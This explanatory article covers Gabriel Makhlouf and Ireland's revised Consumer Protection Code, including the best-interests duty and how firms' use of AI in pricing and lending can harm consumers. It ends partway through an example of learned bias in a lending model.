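# Gabriel Makhlouf on AI, consumer protection and Ireland's revised Consumer Protection Code

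## Who is Gabriel Makhlouf, and what is the Consumer Protection Code?

Ireland's Consumer Protection Code is the rulebook that banks, insurers, lenders and other regulated financial firms must follow when they deal with the public. The Central Bank of Ireland writes it and supervises whether firms comply. The Central Bank reviewed the whole Code from October 2022 to March 2025, partly because financial services had become much more digital. The revised version has applied since 24 March 2026. Gabriel Makhlouf, the Central Bank's Governor, argues that firms must put their customers' best interests at the centre of their decisions as technology changes how they sell, price and lend.

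Makhlouf became Governor on 1 September 2019. He had run the New Zealand Treasury from 2011 to 2019 and had earlier held posts in the UK civil service, according to the Government of Ireland's *Government nominates Gabriel Makhlouf for re-appointment as Governor of the Central Bank*. In March 2026 the Government nominated him for a second term, which began on 1 September 2026 and runs until 2033. He is the first governor since John Hurley to be reappointed, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank governor Makhlouf to be reappointed for second term* (2026).

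### What the Central Bank does

Makhlouf runs Ireland's central bank and sits on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which sets interest rates for the euro area. In The Irish Times' *Makhlouf says Philip Lane would be ‘great’ candidate to succeed Lagarde* (2026), a report of 2 November, he said he had considered supporting a rate rise the week before. Ireland's central bank also authorises and supervises financial firms. *Financial Consumer Protection in Ireland*, a review by the OECD, the intergovernmental body that drafted the international principles on financial consumer protection, says the bank oversees more than 12,500 entities, including retail banks, insurers, payment companies, debt management firms, investment funds and lenders that charge more than 23% a year.

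The Central Bank's legal objectives are set out in one section of the amended statute, available as the Law Reform Commission's *Central Bank Act 1942* (1942). Price stability is the primary objective in its euro-area work. Its objectives also include the stability of the financial system and the proper regulation of financial firms and markets in a way that protects the best interests of consumers.

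Ireland has combined these jobs in their present form only since 1 October 2010. Before that, a Financial Regulator supervised firms and wrote the conduct rules. The Central Bank Reform Act 2010 united the regulator and the central bank under a single board, the Central Bank Commission, which the Governor chairs. According to Mondaq's *Central Bank Reform Act 2010*, the merger was intended to make the new body better able to monitor and react to risks.

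The Central Bank of Ireland's *Consumer Protection Discussion Paper 2022* (2022) gives the fullest argument for keeping one regulator. A bank that collapses hurts its customers however fairly it treated them, so checking that it holds enough capital is a kind of consumer protection. Limits on mortgage lending also protect consumers, because they stop households from taking on loans they cannot afford as well as restraining an unsustainable spiral between credit and house prices. A single regulator can also follow a problem from banking into insurance. The Central Bank argued that countries with several agencies have had to spend heavily on passing information between them.

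The Central Bank is defending its own design here, and the obvious worry is that a supervisor that wants a bank to stay profitable may be slow to act against an unfair practice that earns the bank money. The OECD's review found that the Central Bank's consumer work was well aligned with the international principles. It also recommended that the Central Bank keep explicit consumer and investor protection objectives as it integrated its supervision further, which suggests that the reviewers did not think the integrated model would protect consumers automatically.

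Some consumer complaints fall outside the Central Bank's remit. The Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman settles disputes between individual customers and firms, and the Data Protection Commission enforces data protection law. A customer who objects to how a lender's software used her personal data may therefore need to go to the Commission instead of the Central Bank.

### "The welfare of the people as a whole"

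Makhlouf traces the Central Bank's consumer work to its founding legislation of 1942, which made "the welfare of the people as a whole" the institution's constant and overriding aim. He quoted this phrase in his foreword to the 2022 discussion paper and again in *Opening remarks at the launch of the Consumer Protection Code* (Makhlouf, 2025). In the speech, he also said that everything the Central Bank does, from monetary policy to supervising individual firms, serves the public interest and protects consumers.

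The original provision is narrower than the quotation. Section 6 of the Irish Statute Book's *Central Bank Act, 1942* gave the bank two general duties: to safeguard the integrity of the currency, and to make the people's welfare the predominant aim "in what pertains to the control of credit". The second duty concerned the supply of credit in the economy, not how an insurer should treat a policyholder. In 1998 the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, replaced section 6 with a text that made price stability the primary objective. The phrase does not appear in the Irish Statute Book's version of the replacement.

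So the phrase is best read as a statement of purpose. The Central Bank can rely on its modern objective about consumers' best interests for legal authority to protect them. The present wording of that objective dates from the 2010 merger. The 2022 discussion paper cites the objective in a footnote.

### Whom the Code protects

"Consumer" has a wider meaning in the Code than in ordinary speech. *Navigating the Regulations* (2025), the Central Bank of Ireland's online edition of the rules, defines the term to include individuals, partnerships, clubs, charities and trusts. It also includes companies, unless their turnover in the previous financial year exceeded €5 million or they belong to a group whose combined turnover did. An independent café company with sales of €900,000 is therefore a consumer when it buys insurance. The previous limit was €3 million, according to Arthur Cox's *Consumer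 Protection Regulations and Standards for Business to apply from today* (2026), so more small companies now count as consumers. Some rules apply only to a "personal consumer", meaning an individual acting outside his or her business, trade or profession.

The Code's definition of a regulated firm includes firms authorised in another European Economic Area country that provide regulated services in Ireland, so a firm can be covered without an Irish licence. This matters for app-based banks and payment companies, which often serve several countries from one base.

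The Code's general standards do not cover investment services under the EU's markets rules (known as MiFID), crowdfunding platforms, reinsurance or most of what credit unions do, according to the same online edition from the Central Bank of Ireland. The Central Bank has said it will consult on applying the Code fully to credit unions.

### From the first Code to the 2012 Code

Before 2006, mortgage intermediaries had an interim code, insurers had another, and banks followed a code of practice for credit institutions. The Financial Regulator withdrew these from 1 August 2006 and replaced them with a single text, the Irish Financial Services Regulatory Authority's *Consumer Protection Code* (2006). It took full effect on 1 July 2007, according to a statement to the Oireachtas (2014).

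Makhlouf's argument rests on an idea that was already in the first Code. That Code's general principles required firms to act honestly, fairly and professionally in the best interests of their customers, to use due skill, care and diligence, and not to mislead anyone about a product's advantages or disadvantages. The next revision kept these principles (Oireachtas, 2019). The duty to act in customers' best interests is nearly twenty years older than the Revised Code.

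On 28 October 2010, within a month of the merger, the Central Bank of Ireland opened a consultation on strengthening the Code. It followed this with the *Second Consultation on Review of Consumer Protection Code* (2011), and the two consultations led to the 2012 Code.

The Central Bank of Ireland then kept adding to the 2012 Code. Its *Unofficial Consolidation of the Consumer Protection Code 2012* (2023) lists the additions, including a 2015 addendum for firms that manage loans on behalf of others and extra protections for people with variable-rate mortgages. The Central Bank also credits the Code with enabling some of its main interventions. One concerned banks' mistreatment of customers with tracker mortgages, loans whose interest rate follows a public benchmark such as the European Central Bank's main rate. Another concerned insurers' unfair treatment of loyal customers.

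### The review, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 the Central Bank of Ireland thought that amending the Code piecemeal was no longer enough, citing mobile and online selling, instant payments, new financial technology companies, branch closures and the growing use of data analysis. The dates below come from its *Consumer Protection Code Review* (2025) and the documents published during the review.

| Date | Step |
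|---|---|
| 3 October 2022 | The Central Bank publishes its discussion paper, with ten themes |
| October 2022 to spring 2023 | Six months of engagement: roundtables, meetings and a public survey |
| July 2023 | The Central Bank reports on what it heard and releases the responses |
| 7 March 2024 | Consultation paper CP158 sets out proposed rules |
| 7 June 2024 | The consultation closes with 57 written submissions |
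| 24 March 2025 | The Central Bank publishes the Revised Code |
| 24 March 2026 | The Revised Code begins to apply |

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Feedback Statement on the Consumer Protection Code* (2025) breaks down the 57 submissions by type of respondent. Industry bodies sent 18, individual firms 16, consumer bodies 8, other regulators and State bodies 8, law and consultancy firms 5, and individuals 2. Industry bodies and individual firms together sent 34, about 60% of the total and more than four times as many as consumer bodies.

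The number of letters is a poor measure of influence, and the Central Bank also heard from the public through a survey from December 2022 to April 2023, consumer research and filmed interviews on the streets of Dublin. After the consultation, it softened a proposal on online transactions so that firms would not have to put needless obstacles in a customer's way, and it revised several requirements whose benefits it judged too small for their cost. But it also added a requirement for mortgage lenders to hand over title deeds within ten working days of a request, with some exceptions.

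The result is two sets of regulations, along with guidance on how to apply them. S.I. No. 80 of 2025 (a "statutory instrument", or law that a public body makes under powers from parliament) contains the Standards for Business. These are broad standards of conduct, including the best-interests duty, now worded as "securing customers' interests". S.I. No. 81 of 2025, the Consumer Protection Regulations, contains the detailed rules, including those for digital services, in more than 360 numbered regulations. Some apply across the industry and others to a single sector. Most of the detail carries over from earlier rules. The Central Bank also merged several of its other codes into the new text so that firms would have fewer documents to check.

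### Four terms

An algorithm is a fixed series of steps, done by computer or on paper, that turns an input into a result. A lender uses one when it subtracts rent and existing debts from a person's monthly income and checks whether the remainder covers the repayments on a new loan.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for software that does work which would otherwise require human judgement, usually by finding patterns in large amounts of data. A bank may use it to flag a card payment as possible fraud because the payment doesn't fit the customer's usual spending. The system does this using patterns from millions of earlier payments, without anyone having written a rule for that particular one.

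Automated decision-making means using software to reach a decision about a person, with little or no human involvement. A common example is a phone app that refuses a loan application within seconds. The app may use AI or only a calculation as simple as the lender's sum above, and the applicant usually cannot tell which.

Information asymmetry means that the firm knows much more than the customer about the product, the price or the customer's own behaviour. A mortgage lender has seen how thousands of loans turned out, while a borrower may take out one or two in a lifetime. The problem long predates AI. The Central Bank, following the OECD, treats this imbalance of knowledge and power as one of the basic reasons for regulating finance.

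### Who wrote what

Makhlouf signed the foreword to the 2022 discussion paper and spoke at its launch. He also opened the event on 24 March 2025 at which the Central Bank published the Revised Code. Derville Rowland, then Deputy Governor for Consumer and Investor Protection, did most of the consumer work in between. She appears with Makhlouf in the Central Bank of Ireland's announcement of the discussion paper, *Central Bank launches Consumer Protection Code Review Discussion Paper* (2022). She presented CP158 in a speech, *Deputy Governor Derville Rowland Opening Remarks for Launch of Consultation Paper* (Rowland, 2024), and introduced the feedback statement a year later. Another Deputy Governor, Colm Kincaid, briefed firms on putting the new rules into practice, according to William Fry's *Central Bank speech sets out key priorities for revised CPC implementation*.

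It is not always easy to separate the Governor's words from his colleagues'. In March 2024 Rowland said she wanted to see "a maturing of firms' understanding" of their obligations to consumers, and a year later Makhlouf used the same words in his launch speech. The distinction is clearer on AI. In his foreword and his 2025 speech, he discusses technology, innovation and a "digital world" in general, but does not mention AI. The detailed text on AI is in the Central Bank's institutional papers.

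## What does Makhlouf mean by putting customers' best interests first?

Makhlouf asks firms to think about their customers while they are still deciding what to do. He does not ask them to rank customers above shareholders. The Central Bank's papers provide most of the detail about the best-interests duty, and they add a limit on how a firm may make its money.

### The argument in his speeches

At the launch of the discussion paper on 3 October 2022, Makhlouf (2022) said in *Remarks* that good outcomes for consumers depend on firms acting in their customers' best interests, consumers being able to make informed decisions, and rules that give a proportionate level of protection. At this stage, the firm's duty was one of several conditions. He wanted to reopen the Code because more people were using financial services digitally, though some still preferred the older ways.

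Three days later, in the blog post *Consumers and Engagement* (2022), Makhlouf asked more of firms. He said they had to put consumers' best interests "at the heart of their commercial decision-making" as the industry changed, and to avoid creating risks for consumers. This goes further than asking staff to treat customers fairly, because it also covers senior managers' decisions about which branches to close and which products to drop, which are usually made long before customer service staff hear about them.

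Makhlouf's next statement, *Protecting consumers* (2024), is mostly about the Central Bank itself. He gave the speech on 16 December 2024, when the OECD published its review of the bank's consumer protection work. The Central Bank had volunteered for the review, which he called the first of its kind. He welcomed the OECD's advice on listening to consumers, informing them and measuring the bank's effectiveness by outcomes. He also said that the Code had to be "future-ready", and that consumer protection would be central to day-to-day supervision under a new model starting in January 2025. The review is useful evidence about the supervisor's methods, but much weaker evidence about how Irish firms were treating their customers, because the OECD was assessing the Central Bank.

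Makhlouf (2025) put the point most clearly in *Opening remarks*, when the Central Bank published the Revised Code on 24 March 2025: "Customer interests should not be the afterthought to finalising a strategy." He wanted firms to consider the effects on customers as part of developing their strategy.

Suppose a bank plans to replace its telephone helpline with a chatbot. If it signs the contract and only then asks its compliance staff to write to customers, it has treated the people who use the helpline as an afterthought. In Makhlouf's view, the bank should find out who relies on the helpline, and what would happen to them, while it can still change or drop the plan. He says in the same speech that consumers in vulnerable circumstances are more likely to suffer harm, and that people move in and out of such circumstances over time. The bank therefore has reason to look closely at who uses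 the helpline, and it cannot rely on a fixed list of vulnerable customers.

Makhlouf seems to think firms have their own reason to put customers first, because it pays in the end. In late 2024, as American banks hoped for looser rules under Donald Trump, he told bankers in Dublin that their incentives and the regulator's might not align in the short run, but "in the long run, they certainly do", according to the Irish Examiner's *Central bank chief warns bankers to be 'sensible' in demands*. He also argued that lower standards cost more than they bring in.

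The Central Bank of Ireland's record suggests that long-term consequences can be too distant to restrain firms. Its 2022 discussion paper listed five episodes since the financial crisis in which firms had fallen short and the Central Bank had stepped in. These were the tracker mortgage and insurance pricing cases, the sale of payment protection insurance, the treatment of borrowers in arrears, and insurers' responses to business interruption claims. The Central Bank found it "concerning" that protecting consumers had taken so much intervention. A bank manager whose bonus depends on this year's profits may have left by the time a bad decision harms the bank.

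In these speeches, Makhlouf says that technology creates new risks for consumers, but he does not explain why consumers cannot look after themselves by shopping around. The discussion paper explains that, besides the information asymmetry, firms often have more bargaining power and more time, so a customer may not notice a bad deal or be able to do much about it.

### Where Makhlouf names AI

None of the four texts above mentions AI. Makhlouf does mention it elsewhere, usually in passing. *Better Rules, Better Outcomes* (Makhlouf, 2025), a long speech given on 25 November 2025, was about simplifying rules without lowering standards. In one sentence near the end, he listed AI, digitalisation and new forms of intermediation (new kinds of go-between in finance) as reasons the need for clear and agile regulation would grow.

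In February 2026 Makhlouf told EU ambassadors in Dublin that the rapid advance of AI was among the changes, "all unthinkable a decade ago", that now needed a response, but he was talking about the economy in general (The Irish Times, *Central Bank boss urges Government to save more of State's tax windfall*, 2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *Rein in spending as crisis buffer* reports that when he set out the Central Bank's supervisory priorities, he put the Revised Code and AI in financial services under separate headings. One concern in the Financial Stability Review he launched in 2026 was the use of private credit markets to fund AI, as Holmes reported in *Global financial risks have intensified this year, Central Bank governor says*. That is a risk to lenders and investors, and has little to do with how a bank treats a person applying for a loan.

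Makhlouf came closest to linking AI and consumer protection on 8 October 2026, at the Dublin launch of the book *The Evolution of Bank Governance in the EU*. According to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI*, he said that directors need enough expertise to judge what AI can offer and where it may fall short, and that boards should be ready to challenge management's direction. He thought clearly defined individual roles could help people accept responsibility for decisions and raise concerns. He also named cyber threats, interruptions to essential services and dependence on outside providers as matters for boards, but announced no change of policy.

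With these remarks added, the whole argument runs roughly like this:

1. Technology is changing how people buy and use financial services.
2. Firms know more than their customers, and have more time and bargaining power.
3. A firm that settles its strategy first will discover harm to customers late, when changing course is expensive.
4. Firms should therefore consider customers' interests from the start.
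5. Where a plan involves AI, directors must understand the technology's limits, and everyone must know who answers for the decisions.

The third step is only implied, by the "afterthought" line. The move from the fourth step to the fifth is also inferred, since EconoTimes does not report that Makhlouf mentioned consumers or the Code at the book launch. The inference is still reasonable, because a board can hardly judge how a lending system will affect borrowers if none of its members knows how such systems go wrong.

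It is less clear whether directors can do this in practice. They can know that AI systems make mistakes without noticing that a particular system is wrongly refusing a particular group of people. Directors get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to challenge, so a well-informed board could still miss the problem unless someone tests the system and reports the results directly to the board.

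### The balance between customers and shareholders

The Central Bank of Ireland's 2022 discussion paper contains the fullest account of what "best interests" means. The Bank argued that a firm need not consider its customers alone, because it might not survive to serve them if it did, and because shareholders can fairly expect a reasonable return. The Bank said the firm has to hold the two sets of interests "in equilibrium", with a customer-centred business model that still makes a profit.

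The "equilibrium" favours customers, since the Central Bank also wrote that firms must not disregard or compromise customers' interests for the sake of shareholders. The sensible reading is that a firm may charge for what it provides and cut its costs, but may not earn money from the customer's weak position. The paper supports this reading by ruling out inappropriate gains from information asymmetry or from habits such as inertia, the tendency to stay with a provider without checking the alternatives. A literal reading would rule out almost any price increase, because a higher price benefits shareholders at the customer's expense.

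The Central Bank proposed a set of tests to help firms judge what acting in customers' best interests requires. The main test concerns customers' legitimate expectations. A firm should ask how an "ordinary, time-constrained consumer" would reasonably have understood the information it gave, and what an ordinary consumer in that market would have expected from a firm that put the customer's best interests first.

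The first of these questions is practical. An insurer that puts an important exclusion on page 30 of a policy document can't defend itself by saying the words were there, because an ordinary busy person would not have reached them. The second question is close to circular. The firm has to work out what acting in the customer's best interests requires by imagining what people would expect of a firm that was already doing so. The question may work where customs are settled and most people know what a decent mortgage lender does, but it is less helpful with a new kind of service, about which ordinary consumers may have no expectations.

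Other parts of the outline are firmer:

- A firm may build its service around customers' habits only in a way designed to improve their outcomes. A bank could use a customer's pattern of late payments to send her a reminder, but not to time a fee.
- A firm must use its advantages in information and expertise for the customer's benefit.
- If a contract is materially ambiguous, the firm must read it in the customer's favour.
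- A firm cannot excuse harm to one group of customers by pointing to the good it does for another.
- When a firm finds that it has treated one customer badly, it should check whether others in a similar position have the same problem.

The fourth rule matters for any system that a firm judges by its average results. If a new process helped 95 customers in every 100 and harmed the other five, the firm would still have to deal with those five under the outline.

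The Central Bank suggested that the firms most likely to comply are those that aim for a sustainable, reasonable return on capital, adjusted for risk and measured over a suitable period, though it gave no figure.

### How the idea became a legal duty

In 2022 the Central Bank of Ireland saw arguments for and against writing guidance on customers' best interests. Guidance would let firms plan with more confidence and show customers where their own responsibilities begin. But the more precisely a regulator defines "best interests", the more firms may treat it as a set of rules to satisfy and forget the basic instruction to do the right thing. The Central Bank thought it could get the benefits while limiting this risk.

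The Central Bank then split the duty between law and guidance. The law is the Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank Reform Act 2010 (Section 17A) (Standards for Business) Regulations 2025* (2025), or S.I. No. 80 of 2025, which it made under section 17A of that Act after consulting the Minister for Finance. The first Standard requires a firm to secure its customers' interests. Others require it to act with honesty and integrity, with due skill, care and diligence, and in its customers' best interests, according to Arthur Cox's *IAF/SEAR update business standards regulations published effective 24 March 2026*. The older "best interests" wording therefore remains alongside the new duty to secure customers' interests.

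The more specific Supporting Standards require firms to take customers' interests into account when they design products, services and methods of delivery. They also ban firms from designing products and services to exploit customers' habits unfairly. That ban first appeared in the 2022 outline and is now law.

The guidance explains the Standard through case studies and examples. The Central Bank of Ireland published a draft, *Guidance on Securing Customers' Interests* (2024), with its consultation. It later added an example about digital delivery and clarified what it expects when a customer buys on an "execution-only" basis, where the firm carries out an instruction without giving advice. Investment firms under the MiFID rules and crowdfunding platforms already have a best-interests duty under EU law, and the Central Bank expects them to consider the guidance when they serve consumers in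 Ireland.

Respondents to the consultation broadly welcomed the duty. Most of their objections were requests for clarification, which the Central Bank of Ireland answered in its March 2025 feedback statement.

### Does the duty let firms decide what is good for people?

Some respondents thought "best interests" sounded paternalistic. The phrase can suggest that a third party decides what is good for a person, when the third party should help carry out that person's own wishes. They worried about a conflict with the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which supports adults who have difficulty making decisions alone. Others asked what a firm should do when a customer simply makes an unwise choice.

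The Central Bank of Ireland replied that securing customers' interests does not mean acting on their behalf or taking over decisions they can and should make themselves, and that customers keep their own responsibilities. It saw no conflict with the 2015 Act, since both the Act and the Revised Code require staff to be able to help people who need support. It also updated the guidance to explain what it expects when customers choose badly.

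This deals with the legal worry, because a firm has no licence to overrule a competent adult who wants to cash in a pension early. In practice, though, firms influence choices even when the customer makes the final decision, through the order of the options on a screen or which one is preselected. The duty not to exploit habits addresses this better than the statement about responsibility, because it applies to what the firm designed and leaves the decision to the customer.

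### How can a firm prove that it complied?

Respondents also pointed out that the duty is qualitative, and asked how they could know and show that they were meeting it. The Central Bank of Ireland replied that ticking boxes would never be enough. It said the whole business must be responsible for the duty, not only risk and compliance staff, and each firm must work out for itself what to do. It gave four signs of success: products that meet customers' needs, delivery channels that suit the people who use them, support for customers in vulnerable circumstances, and communication that helps people decide in their own interests. It also referred firms to its guide to consumer protection risk assessment, which describes how they should manage risks to consumers.

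This answers only part of the objection, because the four signs show a firm what to look at but not how good the results must be. In November 2025, Makhlouf repeated that predictability is one of the six principles of the Central Bank's approach to regulation, but a firm that learns what the duty required only when a supervisor criticises it has had little predictability. A few months before the feedback statement came out, the OECD had advised the Central Bank on measuring its own effectiveness by outcomes, so the firms were not alone in finding this difficult.

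An exact test, however, would bring back the danger the Central Bank described in 2022, that firms would obey the words and ignore the purpose. Because Makhlouf emphasises timing, it would be useful for a firm to keep the board papers that show what directors knew about the likely effect on customers before they approved a plan, and what they changed as a result. These papers can also become a formality, but a supervisor can compare them with later complaints.

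Making a whole organisation responsible for a duty also risks leaving no individual responsible for it. Makhlouf's remarks to bank directors in October 2026 help address this risk. If a bank names the person responsible for a lending system, that person has a reason to ask difficult questions about it before the bank starts using it.

### What can the Central Bank expect of a small firm?

Many respondents wanted an assurance that the Central Bank of Ireland would apply the duty proportionately, since a firm can only take steps within its control. The Central Bank answered that every firm has the same responsibility, because every consumer deserves the same protection, but that how a firm meets it should reflect its business, products and customers. It told firms to focus on how their actions may affect customers, given what they know or should reasonably know at the time. It also accepted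 that the duty does not guarantee a good result for every customer or protect people from all potential harms.

This is the most convincing of the replies. A two-person insurance broker can notice that an elderly client has misunderstood a policy without having a research department. The hard case is a small broker that buys its software from a large supplier. It may be unable to inspect a tool it did not build, but its clients are entitled to the same protection as a large insurer's. The reply leaves open how many questions the broker must ask the supplier before it can say that it could not reasonably have known about a fault.

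### Why do firms have no "reasonable steps" defence?

Finally, some respondents wanted the Standards for Business, which apply to firms, to match the conduct standards for individuals. Ireland's Individual Accountability Framework, created by an Act of 2023, sets conduct standards for people in important roles, and those standards include taking reasonable steps. A director who did what she reasonably could to prevent a failure can rely on that. The Standards for Business contain no equivalent for the firm.

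The Central Bank of Ireland replied that it had left the idea out intentionally. The Oireachtas wrote the standards for individuals into the Act and gave the Central Bank a power to set standards for firms. Firms have resources that a single employee lacks, and the Central Bank expects them to use those resources to secure customers' interests.

This is a good reason for a large bank, which can hire more staff, commission tests or delay a launch, while one of its managers may have no power to do any of these. It is a poor reason for a sole trader, because the firm and the individual are in effect the same person with the same resources.

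The gap may also be narrower than it looks, because the Central Bank tells firms to think about outcomes in light of what they should reasonably know, which is close to asking for reasonable care. But this is advice on how to approach the duty, and it doesn't promise to excuse a firm that follows it. In a dispute, a firm would much rather rely on words in the regulations. If a bank's software caused customers harm that careful directors had tried to prevent, the bank might still have to answer for it, even if the directors had met the standards that apply to them.

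## How could AI and automated decisions harm financial consumers?

A firm can use AI to charge some customers more than others for the same service, turn people away, or steer customers without their knowledge. The AI can also repeat the prejudices of the firm's earlier staff. The Central Bank's 2022 discussion paper and Colm Kincaid, then the Bank's Director of Consumer Protection, describe these harms in detail. Kincaid's *Financial consumer protection and market conduct considerations of AI in finance* (2024) was a speech to a roundtable of the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

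Kincaid said AI had great potential to improve the service people receive. But he wanted firms to be able to explain which business problem it would solve and why it was a suitable answer. He also warned them against using it to exploit customers' habits.

### Higher prices for customers who stay

Algorithmic profiling lets a firm use data such as a customer's age, her payments and the websites she visits to infer how she is likely to behave. An insurer would especially like to know whether she will shop around if her premium goes up. The Central Bank of Ireland warned in 2022 that customers cannot see this profiling, and that it can influence what a firm offers them, what it charges and how it sells to them.

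An insurer can make a good guess from its own records about which customers will renew. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing in the Private Car and Home Insurance Markets* (2021) found that 60% of new car insurance customers in 2018 renewed the following year, compared with 87% of customers who had stayed for nine years or more. Older policyholders were also more likely to renew, while people who had collected several quotes or used a broker were less likely to.

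Suppose, with invented figures, that Anna and Brian each cost an insurer €500 a year to cover, and each pays €510. The insurer's software estimates that charging €25 more would reduce Anna's chance of renewing from 98% to 95%, and Brian's from 90% to 20%. The increase would raise the insurer's expected profit on Anna from €9.80 to €33.25 but cut its expected profit on Brian from €9 to €7. The insurer raises only Anna's premium, although she and Brian cost the same to insure.

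If the insurer does this to Anna every year, it is price walking. The table below, also invented, starts in her first year, when she gets a new-customer discount. The last column shows what she would pay if the insurer could never charge her more than its price for a first renewal.

| Year | Expected cost | Premium with price walking | Premium capped at first-renewal price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (new customer) | €500 | €475 | €475 |
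| 2 (first renewal) | €500 | €510 | €510 |
| 3 | €500 | €535 | €510 |
| 4 | €500 | €560 | €510 |
| 5 | €500 | €585 | €510 |
| Total | €2,500 | €2,665 | €2,515 |

Price walking costs Anna €150 over the five years, though her risk has not changed.

To find out how common this was in Ireland, the Central Bank of Ireland examined 11 insurance providers, which accounted for more than 90% of private car and home insurance policies. It read over 2,000 documents, carried out 44 inspections and analysed almost 11 million policy records from 2017 to 2019. It also surveyed 5,466 policyholders and linked their answers to their records. For each policy, it divided the premium by the insurer's estimate of what the policy would cost to provide. A result of 1.10 means the customer paid €1.10 for every euro of expected cost.

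In home insurance, customers renewing for the first time paid an average of €1.02 per euro of expected cost. Those who had stayed for at least nine years paid €1.35, or 32% more. On a policy with an expected cost of €350, they would pay €473 instead of €357. In car insurance, the long-standing customers paid 14% more. Older people paid more relative to their cost because they tended to have been with their insurer longer. The Central Bank did not find that the practice specifically disadvantaged vulnerable customers, but it found that firms were not checking whether it did.

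Many drivers could hardly have noticed differential pricing, which means charging people different prices for reasons other than risk and the cost of serving them. Long-standing customers were less risky on average, so the expected cost of insuring them fell the longer they stayed, but their premiums stayed roughly flat. Survey respondents tended to feel fairly treated when their premium had not changed. Some firms had themselves failed to recognise or acknowledge that they used differential pricing.

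The review is strong evidence that insurers charged loyal customers more, but much weaker evidence about AI. The Central Bank measured premiums, and insurers don't need AI to charge loyal customers more, since a spreadsheet is enough to track how many years each customer has stayed. AI could make the practice more precise by identifying people like Anna before they have any history of loyalty.

### What the 2022 ban changed

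The Central Bank banned price walking for home and motor insurance from 1 July 2022. Under the Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank (Supervision and Enforcement) Act 2013 (Section 48(1)) (Insurance Requirements) Regulations* (2022), an insurer may not charge a customer more at a second or later renewal than it would charge the same customer at a first renewal. It must also review its pricing every year and check that its models do not produce higher prices the longer customers stay. The regulations do not mention AI, and the ban applies whether or not an insurer uses it to set prices.

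Ireland was the first EU country to introduce such a ban, according to gov.ie's *Minister Carroll MacNeill welcomes the Central Bank’s Review of Differential Pricing Regulations*. The Revised Code consolidates the rules, as Mondaq's *Consumer Protection Regulations impact on insurance* explains.

The ban seems to have worked. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations* (2023) compared the earlier records with policies from the last three months of 2022. Home insurance customers of nine years or more had been paying 33 cent more per euro of expected cost than customers renewing for the first time. That difference fell to 9 cent, and the difference in car insurance fell from 16 cent to 1 cent. The Central Bank discussed the remaining differences with firms and accepted that they had other causes, such as the mix of customers and sales channels.

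In car insurance, long-standing customers' average premium fell from €1.25 to €1.14 per euro of expected cost, while new customers' rose from €0.98 to €1.05, so the gap narrowed partly because new customers' premiums went up. It is unclear how much of either change the ban caused, because other things in the market may also have changed since 2019.

The ban also does not rule out a different kind of profiling. If the insurer quotes Anna €535 at her first renewal because its software predicts that she will not shop around, it has not charged her more for staying a long time. The insurer must still check in its yearly review that its models are consistent with acting in customers' best interests. The Central Bank of Ireland also reported that EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, said in 2023 that repeated price increases based on a customer's low tendency to shop around break EU rules. A single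 high quote is harder to challenge on that ground.

Different prices for similar customers are not always harmful. Discounts for new customers encourage insurers to compete, and some people may be able to afford a product only because others pay more for it. The Central Bank therefore did not restrict new-customer discounts. Software may also help customers shop around. Kincaid spoke of an emerging "algorithmic consumer". If Anna's phone compared quotes for her every year, an insurer would gain less from her inertia.

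Older evidence suggests that personalised prices were once rare in online shopping. For the European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018), researchers posed as shoppers on 160 websites selling TVs, sports shoes, hotel rooms and airline tickets. They saw price differences in only 6% of comparisons between identical products, and the median difference was below 1.6%. This result is only mildly reassuring. The Commission warned that pricing algorithms are hard to detect with this method. An insurer also knows far more about its customers than a shoe shop does.

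### People who can't get online and people who are too risky to serve

The Central Bank's research for the 2022 discussion paper found that 94% of consumers in Ireland had access to a digital device and that 80% used digital technology for financial services. So about 6% had no access to a device, and roughly another 14% had access but did not use it for financial services. Some of these people may have preferred a branch. Others would have struggled with an app, and they lose out when a bank closes the branch or makes its telephone line hard to reach.

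This kind of exclusion can happen without AI. The Central Bank of Ireland also recognised that digital services help many people because they are available all day, widen the choice of providers and make payments faster and cheaper. A bank can keep these benefits and still offer a telephone line to people who need one.

AI is more directly involved when a firm uses it to sort people by risk. For example, an insurer might expect average claims of €300 a home in a town of 100 homes and charge everyone €330. It might then buy better data and discover that 90 of the homes will cost about €200 each and the other ten about €1,200. With the same 10% margin, it would charge €220 for the safer homes and €1,320 for the riskier ones. Ninety households would save €110 a year, but the other ten would have to pay an extra €990 or go without insurance. The insurer might even refuse to quote for those ten.

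Other insurers would find it hard to keep charging €330, because the owners of the safer homes would leave for the cheaper policy. Insurers that had not sorted their customers would be left with the homes that cost more to insure. Exclusion can therefore spread through a market even if no one intends it, so inadvertent exclusion needs attention too. Kincaid wanted the Central Bank to monitor whether AI shut people out "inadvertently or by design".

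The Central Bank's test for price walking would not detect this harm. Every household in the town pays €1.10 per euro of expected cost, so the ratio looks fair. The 2021 review also analysed only policies that insurers had written, so its data left out anyone they had refused. To measure exclusion, a supervisor would need records of refusals and of people who gave up after seeing the price, and would then have to estimate how many of them an older method would have accepted. Kincaid gave no figures for this in his speech.

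Finer sorting can also help some people get products they would otherwise be refused. A lender with a crude rule might refuse anyone who has never had a loan, while one with better data could see that an applicant has paid her rent on time for five years. The discussion paper mentions faster and more accurate assessments of creditworthiness as a benefit of AI. Whether more people gain than lose will vary by product.

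### Bias that nobody programmed

The Central Bank of Ireland wrote in 2022 that AI can remove unintended human bias from decisions, "so long as the bias is not programmed into algorithms". This condition is too weak if "programmed" means that someone wrote a biased rule, because a system that learns from past data can pick up a bias that no programmer put there.

Suppose a lender has 2,000 past applicants, all equally able to repay. Half belong to group A and half to group B. The lender's staff approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The lender trains a model to copy these decisions. It tries to make the model fair by deleting the column that records each applicant's group, but it keeps their addresses.

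| Area | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Approved by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| North side | 900 | 100 | 760 of 1,000 |
| South side | 100 | 900 | 440 of 1,000 |

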